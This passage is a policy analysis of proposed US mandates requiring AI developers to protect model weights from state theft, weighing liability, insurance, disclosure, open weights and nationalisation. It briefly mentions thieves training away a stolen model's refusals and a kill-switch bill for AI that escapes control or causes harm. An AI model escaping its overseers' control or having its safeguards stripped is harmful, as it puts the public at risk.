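In June, while the litigation was under way, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on military and intelligence AI. It directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can disable a system the military depends on or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it.

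The clause on adversaries could require a developer to defend its training systems against sabotage by a state, but it doesn't cover a thief who copies the weights and leaves the system working normally. The administration was willing to use contract termination to secure control over the AI it buys, but for protecting developers' technology more generally, the memorandum relies on voluntary partnerships with "willing" companies, of the kind described in the previous section.

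The exceptions also show that dependence on a supplier weakens the threat to stop buying from it. The memorandum is meant to reduce that dependence by having agencies buy from several vendors. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, but not with Anthropic. With several comparable suppliers, officials can drop one that refuses to improve its security. If all of them refuse the same expensive requirement, the government must relax it or go without their products.

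## Liability, insurance and disclosure in place of prescribed controls

A developer can avoid the security terms in government contracts by declining the contracts, but it can still be sued. Some legal scholars would therefore govern frontier AI mainly through the consequences of security failures. A developer would have to pay for the harm done by a model it let someone steal, insure against that harm, or disclose how well it guards its models, but it would choose its own defences. No agency would need to define the four independent layers in RAND's SL4 benchmark, and developers could change their methods as attackers changed theirs.

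A RAND survey gives this approach some support. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of measure over three rounds in early 2025. The experts found incentives to discover and disclose risks, along with voluntary standards, the most promising, and mandatory standards and audits among the least. But they doubted most of the 11, partly because they thought federal action unlikely. The survey is also weak evidence about defending models against spies, because it concerned catastrophic harm from AI in general.

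### Liability for a stolen model

Under negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the developer pays no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* would extend it to frontier AI.

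Today a court would probably treat the theft of a model as a question of negligence. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that products liability, the law on defective goods, which in some cases imposes liability without fault, covers only what a company has sold or distributed, not a model stolen while the company was storing it. Negligence law would cover that theft. It would also cover a foreign adversary's interception of a model on its way to the government for classified testing. This matters because the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill would require developers to hand over weights on request.

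Courts and economists often explain reasonable care with a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It requires a company to take a precaution if the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In a hypothetical example, a theft would do $5 billion of damage to outsiders, and a developer could buy two security upgrades, A and B.

| Security | Cost per year | Chance of theft per year | Expected damage per year |
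|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Nothing extra | 10% | $500 million |
| With A | $200 million | 4% | $200 million |
| With A and B | $600 million | 2% | $100 million |

Upgrade A costs $200 million and prevents $300 million of expected damage, so the developer is obliged to install it. Upgrade B costs another $400 million and prevents only $100 million, so the developer isn't obliged to add it. A developer that skipped A and lost the weights would owe the full $5 billion, but it would owe nothing if it had installed A and lost them anyway. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, so they don't have to do these sums.

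Under strict liability, the developer would make the same purchases, because B would still cost more than it saved. But the developer would also pay for the thefts that got past A, an average of $200 million a year, so it would gain from inventing a cheaper version of B. This is one reason the law professor Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers strict liability. In his view, negligence requires only well-established practices and gives companies little reason to look for new ones.

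The result depends heavily on which harms a court will count. If a state steals a model to catch up with American developers, the loss to national security is real, but no particular person has suffered an injury to sue over. If half of the $5 billion is of this kind, Upgrade A would prevent only $150 million of countable damage, and the developer would no longer have a duty to make the upgrade. The calculation therefore leaves out much of the harm that worries supporters of a mandate.

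Negligence law is also hard to apply to defences that don't yet exist. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and a court can't easily blame a company for failing to achieve it. Ramakrishnan, writing about the release of dangerous models, notes that judges sometimes find an activity too risky to carry on at all. One of his examples is a 1951 English case in which a judge remarked that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. By the same logic, a court might find a developer negligent for keeping a model it couldn't protect. That would be a bold ruling, since the developer could comply only by deleting the model or not training it.

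### Suing over a theft by a state

A developer might not escape liability by arguing that it is itself a victim and that the blame lies with the spy who stole the model and the person who misused it. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation that stored anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often recognise such a duty when the stolen thing is dangerous and the harm is severe and highly foreseeable. Public warnings about Chinese interest in American labs make a theft easier to foresee.

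Causation would be harder to prove. The victim of a cyberattack would first have to show that the attackers used the stolen model. The developer's logs can help show this when an ordinary customer misuses a model, but they don't record the use of a stolen copy. The victim would also have to show that reasonable security would have stopped the theft. The more capable the attacker, the more easily the developer could argue that upgrade A would not have stopped the theft either.

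Courts have sometimes relaxed these requirements. A 1998 appeals court decision, which Ramakrishnan discusses, allowed a finding of causation where negligence had raised the chance of the type of accident that happened. This reasoning might get a case to a jury. It would help plaintiffs most where the developer had neglected cheap, well-known measures, and least where the developer had met SL3 but was breached by a top-priority operation.

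The best evidence about the thief may also be secret. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign service has the weights, and even what it has done with them, but refuse to reveal how it found out. The US government can use the state secrets privilege to keep such evidence out of court even when the dispute is between private parties, so a victim could lose a case that officials knew was sound.

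A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer's total assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three safety regimes to choose from. The last two columns show what his numbers imply for a developer that is always liable.

| Regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus developer's expected loss | Cost plus society's expected loss |
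|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so it picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a better incentive, because a careful company might escape liability altogether. His numbers support this only in part. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer pays $50 million for it and faces no liability, which is less than the $60 million it would expect to pay under the basic regime. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive regime, the developer does better to choose the basic one and risk liability.

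This problem has shrunk for the richest developers. After its stock market listing in November, Anthropic could pay a judgment far larger than $5 billion. The problem remains serious for smaller developers, and for any company liable for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Weil would collect damages before a catastrophe happens, by allowing punitive damages in near misses. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of harm to 100 people in a way that reveals a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so he would let each victim recover an extra $20 million. He admits that courts normally require malice or recklessness for such awards and dislike large multiples of the ordinary damages. Legislation could change both rules. But the method depends on small disasters happening before large ones, and there is no small disaster when a state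 secretly copies a model.

Weil, a leading advocate of liability, argues that it should be the centre of AI policy. But he concedes that developers may be unable to stop hackers working for a state, and that this may justify some prescriptive regulation together with direct government help on cybersecurity. On state theft, his position is therefore close to that of people who would pair duties with government help.

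### Insurance

Insurance can turn a developer's distant risk of being sued into a yearly premium. If an insurer covered the $5 billion of damage in the first example and charged only the expected cost, upgrade A would cut the developer's premium from $500 million to $200 million. That saving would exceed the price of the upgrade, and the developer would receive it without waiting for a theft or a trial.

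*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist founded a company that insures AI, and Trout advises it, so all three have a commercial interest in the idea. Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that can't be sued has little reason to buy it. Comments published in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) reject the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

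Cyber insurance is the closest test of the theory, and it has mostly disappointed. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would spread good security practice. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Insurers rely on questionnaires, which can show that a company uses encryption but not whether the encryption is set up properly. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones when attackers keep changing their methods, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry.

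Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multifactor authentication standard. But multifactor authentication is an SL1 measure on RAND's scale, and an insurer can check for it far more easily than it can check whether a data centre would withstand an intelligence service.

State attacks are also hard to insure against, because one attacker could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, told its underwriters to exclude state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies starting in March 2023. Mallesons' *Lloyd’s of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for “state backed cyber-attack* warns of disputes over who was behind an attack. If no government names the culprit, the insurer has to prove that a state was involved and may need the same secret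 evidence that a victim would need in a lawsuit.

The Lloyd's bulletin *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) sorts the permitted exclusion clauses into types. Type 1 excludes every state-backed attack, in war or peace. Types 2 and 3 exclude attacks that form part of a war and peacetime attacks that significantly impair a state, though Type 3 still covers some losses outside the impaired country. Type 2 and Type 3 clauses might not apply to a spy who copies weights and leaves every system running, so a developer with such a policy might recover some of its own costs. Whether the policy would also pay people later harmed by the stolen model would depend on its other terms.

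DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) notes that the same rules don't bind the whole market, so insurers outside Lloyd's may be more generous. But insurers are generally wary of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Those policies cover businesses of all kinds, so this is only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

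Weil would require developers to have insurance or enough capital of their own before deploying a model, with the required amount rising as models become more dangerous. If insurers declined to cover theft by states, this rule would either prevent all but the richest companies from deploying models or allow policies that excluded such theft. The rule would also apply only from deployment, and a spy can steal a model before then.

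American nuclear law shows how a government can make an uninsurable industry insurable. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to buy insurance and limits their total liability. Each owner carries a private policy for its site, and after a serious accident all the owners contribute to a shared pool. The public bears the risk of losses above the limit. Weil rejects this arrangement for AI. He argues that the cap does little damage to nuclear safety because regulators know how to make reactors safe. Since nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe, he argues, its developers should bear the worst risks themselves.

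Defence against spies falls somewhere between the two cases. Engineers know how to reach SL3, and RAND has described SL4 in some detail, so a regulator could tie a liability cap to those levels without guesswork. A cap with no security standard would be a subsidy. If the limit were $15 billion and a theft could cause $100 billion in damage, the developer would have no financial reason to prevent the last $85 billion of harm.

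### Disclosure

Liability can discourage companies from looking for their own weaknesses. Ramakrishnan observes that a company that investigates its risks creates evidence against itself, and that knowing about those risks may expose it to punitive damages. If a lab hired hackers to attack its network and left some of the faults they found unrepaired, plaintiffs could use the findings to show that the lab knew about them. Schwarcz and Wolff add that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data for fear that plaintiffs will obtain it.

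In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, designed a bill to address this problem. PYMNTS reports that he split it off from the Great American AI Act because he thought a narrower bill would win bipartisan support more easily. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department designate the models that could threaten national security or public safety. Their developers would have seven days to report certain events, such as the theft of weights or an attempted theft with a credible chance of success.

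The bill would also require developers to report near misses, meaning serious incidents that were likely to happen and were prevented only by luck or something else unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. A report would describe any suspected attacker, the method of attack and the weakness it exploited. The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing, and could share reports with intelligence agencies. Failure to report could cost a developer up to $2 million a day. The bill's definition of weights covers anything sufficient to reproduce or run the model, so stealing algorithmic insights alone would probably not count as stealing weights.

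In return, nobody could obtain a report through public records laws or use it as evidence against the company that filed it. No government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it, except for breaches of the reporting duty. Victims could still sue using evidence they found independently, and agencies could still act to contain a danger.

Keeping incident reports from customers and investors, and barring regulators from using them against the developer, should make the reports more candid but would also remove most of the pressure to improve security. The main benefit would be early warning, which is worth having because an agency that knew how a spy had entered one lab could alert the others.

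In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes much stronger consequences for an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its security. Ortega modelled the scheme on American practice in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens.

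Theft fits his definition well. If a company's case rests on the model's refusal to help with cyberattacks, a theft would weaken that claim even if nobody had yet used the copy, because a thief can train the refusals away. But Ortega's scheme covers only publicly released models, so Congress would have to extend it to protect models still in training.

Securities law offers another route for listed companies. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, they had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and describe each year how they managed such risks. The attorney general could delay a disclosure that threatened national security. Anthropic's listing makes this route more relevant than it was a year ago. But the materiality test is meant to protect shareholders, so a developer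 that lost no sales because of a state's theft could reasonably conclude that the theft was not material.

The remaining option is to publish each developer's security level, so that customers could avoid weak companies and insurers could charge them more. Attackers could also use the list to find the weakest company. That would be valuable to a criminal group with the resources for only one attempt, but much less useful to a leading state, which can run enough OC4 operations in a year to try every frontier developer several times. A state would gain more if the disclosures included details, such as an unrepaired fault or a missing control, or revealed that a company had noticed its intrusion.

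Confidential filing would keep those details from attackers. The FRONTIER Act would allow some confidentiality. According to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), large developers would publish a redacted version of their annual audit report and could leave sensitive security information out of their other published reports. But if filings are secret, outsiders can't tell a good one from an empty one. The files would also become a target, since one office would hold descriptions of every lab's weaknesses. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen millions of people's clearance records from its personnel office. A law could reduce both problems by having the level and an assessor's confirmation of it published, while the detailed plans stay at the company for inspectors to read.

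### Using the same tools alongside a mandate

Each of these tools would work better alongside a security standard than without one. Courts commonly treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a law that required SL4 would spare jurors from deciding what reasonable care against a foreign intelligence service means. Congress could also reward compliance by limiting the liability of developers that pass inspection. A complete exemption would go too far, because it would leave companies no reason to do more than the standard required. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law at length, still calls reliance on liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and he wants regulation before the harm occurs.

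An official inspection would give insurers a trustworthy measure of a company's security, which Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers lacked. The government could then offer to cover losses from state attacks above a certain amount, as the cyber insurance industry has at times requested, but only for developers that met the standard. This would keep the useful part of the nuclear bargain and tie the public subsidy to better defences.

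Incident reports could help officials keep a standard up to date, since they would show which defences had failed. Moran's bill would hinder this, because it forbids any government to use a report to regulate the developer that filed it. Congress could keep the rule that bars the use of reports in lawsuits and let the Commerce Department use them to revise requirements for all developers at once, as Ortega proposes. A company would then face no special penalty for reporting a theft, though it might still hesitate if it expected the new requirements to be expensive.

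## The case against a mandate

Opponents of a mandate would leave security to the developers' judgment and to voluntary cooperation with the government. They include venture capitalists, companies that publish open models or profit from them, free-market think tanks and the Trump administration.

Most critics have argued against related policies, not against a duty to keep out spies. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, objects to government vetting of new models, which he thinks would add little security while harming innovation and competition. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) compares models to publications, which the American government does not approve in advance. A security duty does not require approving individual models, because inspectors can examine a data centre whatever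 its models can do. The objection to pre-approval does apply to the licences in Harris and colleagues' plan, and partly to SAFE-AI, whose regulator could halt training.

Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault and McCune (2025) argue in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that rules should target harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) summarise the reasoning as a belief that developers should be free to experiment without "burdensome licensing regimes and thickets of technical standards". President Trump's June order takes a similar approach. According to the National Law Review, it tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it places no compliance burden on developers.

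Punishing misuse does little against theft by a state, because American courts usually cannot reach foreign intelligence officers. The developer is the only party the law can easily reach, so opponents of a mandate need reasons for not giving the developer that duty.

### Start-ups and fixed costs

a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda* accuses dominant companies of seeking "a wall of laws and regulations" to keep new competitors out. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, wrote that large technology companies had used forums on Capitol Hill to promote licensing that would largely cut out their competitors.

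Security rules could burden small developers more than large ones because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a security programme costs $50 million a year whatever the size of the company, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25 percent of it, while a start-up with $200 million would spend 25 percent.

Mitch and colleagues found evidence that security rules are a barrier to entry in defence contracting. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that the rules on classified information and contractors' cybersecurity make it hard to enter the market. The costs continue after the first year, because companies must upgrade systems, update plans and train staff. Some small firms have given up defence work or never sought it. This evidence comes largely from the firms' own reports, and these firms could sell to other customers. A frontier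 developer under a mandate could not avoid the rules by changing customers, so the barrier might be higher.

Outcome-based standards don't necessarily help, since each company has to assess its own risks and write its own plan. Small health-care providers struggled to do this under federal privacy rules because they lacked the expertise.

The main reply is that a high threshold would spare small companies. SAFE-AI applies its duties to defend against state attackers only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At GPT-4's cost per operation, such a run would cost about $390 million, though computing has become cheaper since. A company that can raise that much for one training run could probably also raise $50 million for security.

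This reply works for the many start-ups that build products on other companies' models. It is weaker for a start-up that hopes to overtake the leading developers, because such a company would have to prepare its defences years before crossing the threshold, when it had little revenue. The objectors would have a strong case if well-funded start-ups stopped just below the threshold, or if investors refused to back new frontier developers because of security costs rather than the price of chips. No law has yet required developers to defend against state attackers, so nobody can check for either effect.

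OpenAI has asked for a federal duty to protect unreleased weights, which lends some support to the suspicion that incumbents want security rules for their own advantage. But a company that wanted to use security costs to keep out competitors would have reason to propose a stricter standard than OpenAI or Anthropic has proposed.

### Competition with China

The Trump administration's main argument against regulating developers is that it would help China. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order within hours of taking office, on the ground that it threatened to slow innovation and cede the American lead (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The same objection would apply far more strongly to a duty to rebuild data centres. In its recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan, a16z warned that rules which stop small companies from competing could surrender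 American leadership to China.

Aschenbrenner's reply, that progress at 90 percent speed is better than progress that a rival steals, depends on how far ahead American labs are.

Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead of Chinese developers and a mandate slows the labs by 10 percent. They then lose about 1.2 months of their lead each year. If a single theft would erase the whole lead, the mandate preserves more of the lead than it gives up only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 12). With a three-month lead, it would have to cut the chance by more than 40 points. The objection therefore gets stronger as Chinese developers catch up, because they have less to gain from theft while the mandate slows American labs just as much. The calculation leaves out sabotage and the use of a stolen model in cyberattacks, both of which strengthen the case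 for a mandate.

Chinese developers are close in some respects. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 assessment by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole exercise once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times. On 41 harder tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of breach, which the best closed models achieved on about 20.

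Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is real but narrowing. The assessment covered only hacking, and the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so it doesn't show how many months separate the two countries. But it suggests a thief would still gain something.

The objection would be much stronger if labs that adopted SL4 measures slowed by far more than 10 percent, or if Chinese progress owed little to stolen work. Companies could measure and publish the slowdown. Evidence about what China has stolen, and how much it helped, will probably stay classified.

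### Standards that go out of date

The Center for Data Innovation points out that development cycles for AI models often last only months. The Pentagon, by contrast, took about six years to finalise its cybersecurity certification for contractors. Opponents fear that a regulator would require defences against attacks that were already several years old.

Mitch and colleagues give an example from the chemical industry. A government review in 2020 found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade. Some plants thought the guidance no longer applied to them. The programme used outcome-based standards, which should age more slowly than lists of controls, but the advice on meeting them still went out of date. The programme's legal authority then expired in 2023, and a statute that AI companies had to plan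 their data centres around could lapse in the same way.

Prescriptive standards can also direct effort to the wrong place. A rule that requires a fence may suit a factory, but a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus would do better to control access to that building. A security expert whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed warned that companies may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished the list. Another interviewee, a security manager, however, said that the detailed rules on classified information were easier to follow because they left so little ambiguity.

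Rules about access and vetting could last for years even if developers release new models rapidly, because a developer may train several generations of models in the same building, on the same network and with the same staff. Rules about software defences are more likely to become outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding software flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

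A statute could allow for this by naming the class of attacker and requiring a technical body to set the controls and review them regularly. It could also copy the payment card industry, which lets a company replace a required control with another if it can show that the replacement meets the same objective. Both methods need officials with enough expertise to judge what a company proposes.

Government test attacks could show whether opponents are right that a mandate would produce paperwork rather than security. If testers breached labs that had passed their audits as often as labs that had failed, the audits would be of little use. Mitch and colleagues could not make this comparison for the industries they studied, because too little information about companies' actual security is public.

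### Open models

Some developers publish their model weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A legal duty to keep weights secret would conflict with this practice, whatever level of security it required.

The FRONTIER Act's provision covers "nonpublic weights", and OpenAI's proposal covers "unreleased" ones, so a company could still choose to publish its weights. But the reasoning behind a mandate might lead legislators to limit publication too. If Congress required SL4 because a stolen model could endanger the public, it would be hard to explain why a company could give the same model to everyone, including foreign intelligence services.

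Supporters of open models already worry about such limits. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia and other companies published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* interprets as an argument for spreading AI through the whole economy. The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later wrote that the freedom to build with AI should not belong to "a handful of companies", though he also called for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*).

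Commercial interests influence both sides. Open models create customers for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the day of the letter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed it. *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (Tech.eu, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI and Google did sign, so they may have joined later.

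Anthropic did not sign, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the company also opposes blanket bans on open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to parts of Huang's position because he thinks sufficiently capable open models could help people make biological weapons. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* also quotes a White House official who described "strong support" for open-weight models as the administration's long-standing policy.

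The fear of losing users to China has some basis. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* says that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It also cites a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in which open Chinese models accounted for up to 30 percent of AI use in some weeks of 2025. The figures come from an investor that favours open models, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

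In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compares restricting open weights with monitoring the risks and with accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions could make it harder for rival states to build on American models and gain a strategic advantage. But they could also hinder outside safety research and push investment and talent abroad, and the risks of open weights would remain if other countries kept publishing them. Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

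NTIA considered limits on publishing model weights, not a duty to prevent their theft, so its findings count against a mandate only if the mandate leads to such limits. Such limits could also come without a mandate. One House bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices.

A security duty might coexist with open release if it applied to a company's newest models and ended when the company published them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a related bargain. Labs would get the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate against theft and distillation, and in return they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight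 Models* rejects bans but would still make open developers reduce the risks of their models.

Supporters of open models would have good evidence against a mandate if developers that had regularly published weights stopped after it took effect and cited it as the reason. They would also be right if a regulator treated publishing weights as a security failure.

### Opposing any mandate or only one at SL5

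A person can accept a legal duty to reach SL3 or SL4 but reject one at SL5. SAFE-AI, for example, stops at SL4. A16z's preference for regulating the use of AI would rule out a binding standard at any level, as would a belief that the danger is imaginary. In 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist called worries about societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous" in an interview that Mitch and colleagues cite.

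The security level changes the strength of some objections.

| Objection | At SL3 or SL4 | At SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Matter most to start-ups about to cross the threshold | Could exclude all but the richest companies unless the government builds the facilities |
| Competition with China | Depends on how much the controls slow research | Stronger, because isolated networks restrict researchers and customers |
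| Ageing standards | Many controls are well known, though some SL4 measures lack a formal standard | Engineers are still developing some of the technology, so an early rule could lock in a poor design |
| Open release | Applies in full | Applies in full |

Supporters of a mandate can answer much of the opposition by requiring a lower level of security, but that would leave the most valuable models exposed to a state's top-priority operations.

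### The voluntary alternative

The most developed alternative to a mandate is industry certification. In Mitch and colleagues' version, a consortium of AI companies would write security standards, and outside auditors would check the members. The consortium would publish a list of certified companies and could remove those that failed. Mitch and colleagues rate this option medium-low for security because a consortium might weaken its standards to attract members, but they expect it to burden companies much less than a mandate would.

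The American electricity industry relied on voluntary standards for years, but some power companies did not fully follow them. The industry's own organisation asked Congress for legal powers and received them in 2005. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than power companies, which might make agreement easier, but they also compete directly with each other.

Nvidia helped create another voluntary body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026. According to Tech.eu, its members share tools for AI safety and cyber defence, and its website lists more than 100 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, so the alliance lacks several of the companies whose weights a state would most want to steal.

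The October House bill on distillation, the AI Cyber Defense Act, could also be slow to produce results. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have to publish its voluntary standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for developing them.

Opponents of a mandate will have less influence in the next Congress, but the president could still veto one. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

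## Whether a mandate leads to state control of the companies

Some opponents of a mandate fear that a legal duty to keep out foreign spies would end with the government running the AI companies. Some people who want stronger security hope it would, at least for the most advanced models. Both groups think a company can't stop a leading state's top-priority operations unless its own government vets staff, tests networks and perhaps houses the models. They disagree about what the government would do with that access.

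Strictly, nationalisation means that the government takes ownership of a company, but a government can own part of a company without controlling it. In 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel and took no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. When asked about similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump replied, "I might". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund. A 5 percent stake, which OpenAI has reportedly discussed, would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it has sought. The public would share in the profits, but the donation would not change who has access to the weights.

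State control depends more on who owns the weights, who decides on release and who may be hired than on the security mandate itself. Existing industries use five broad arrangements. None of these industries handles model weights, so the table applies their rules for designs, sites and secrets by analogy.

| Level of control | Existing example | Who owns the weights | Who decides on release | Who may be hired |
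|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Chemical companies | The company | The company, though a regulator may be able to block it | Anyone the company chooses, within employment law |
| Regulated utility | Electricity companies | The company | The company, on prices and terms that a regulator approves | Anyone the company chooses, with required background checks for sensitive posts |
| Cleared defence contractor | Makers of military aircraft | The company, with broad government rights over work that the government funded | The government, for anything classified | US citizens with clearances, for classified work |
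| Contractor-run national laboratory | Los Alamos | Usually the government | The government | People whom the contractor hires and the government clears |
| Public ownership | The NSA | The government | The government | Government employees |

A utility generally has to serve every customer in its area on equal terms, so an AI developer regulated as a utility could not choose its own customers. A defence contractor has more freedom over technology that it developed with its own money. Private investors paid for today's frontier models, so a developer could probably become a contractor and keep its weights.

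### Where the proposals fall

Most proposed mandates would subject developers only to ordinary regulation. SAFE-AI's regulator could halt training, and Harris and colleagues would require a licence to train, so both proposals would give officials some control over what a company builds. The company would still own its models and choose most of its staff.

Several newer proposals would give the government similar power for reasons other than theft. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The shutdown mechanism would not work on a stolen copy,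 because a thief could remove it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested on 30 November that the government should have authority to block training or releases. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of Axios reporting, adds that he proposed placing evaluators inside the labs and waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. He fears that the large companies would control the rules, which is a different concern from state control of the companies.

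Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed much stricter limits on release. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, his bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence. Officials could break up companies that violated the law, but the government would not take them over.

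Section 1513 would make a developer more like a defence contractor, but only for systems that the Pentagon acquires. Nevo's government-owned SL5 sites would be similar to the national laboratories. A company that put a model there could still own the weights, but it would depend on the government for access to them.

### The case for a government project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating. Despite the comparison, the companies would have become government contractors,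 not government property. The commission's aim was to win the race to develop this kind of AI, and neither measure set a security standard.

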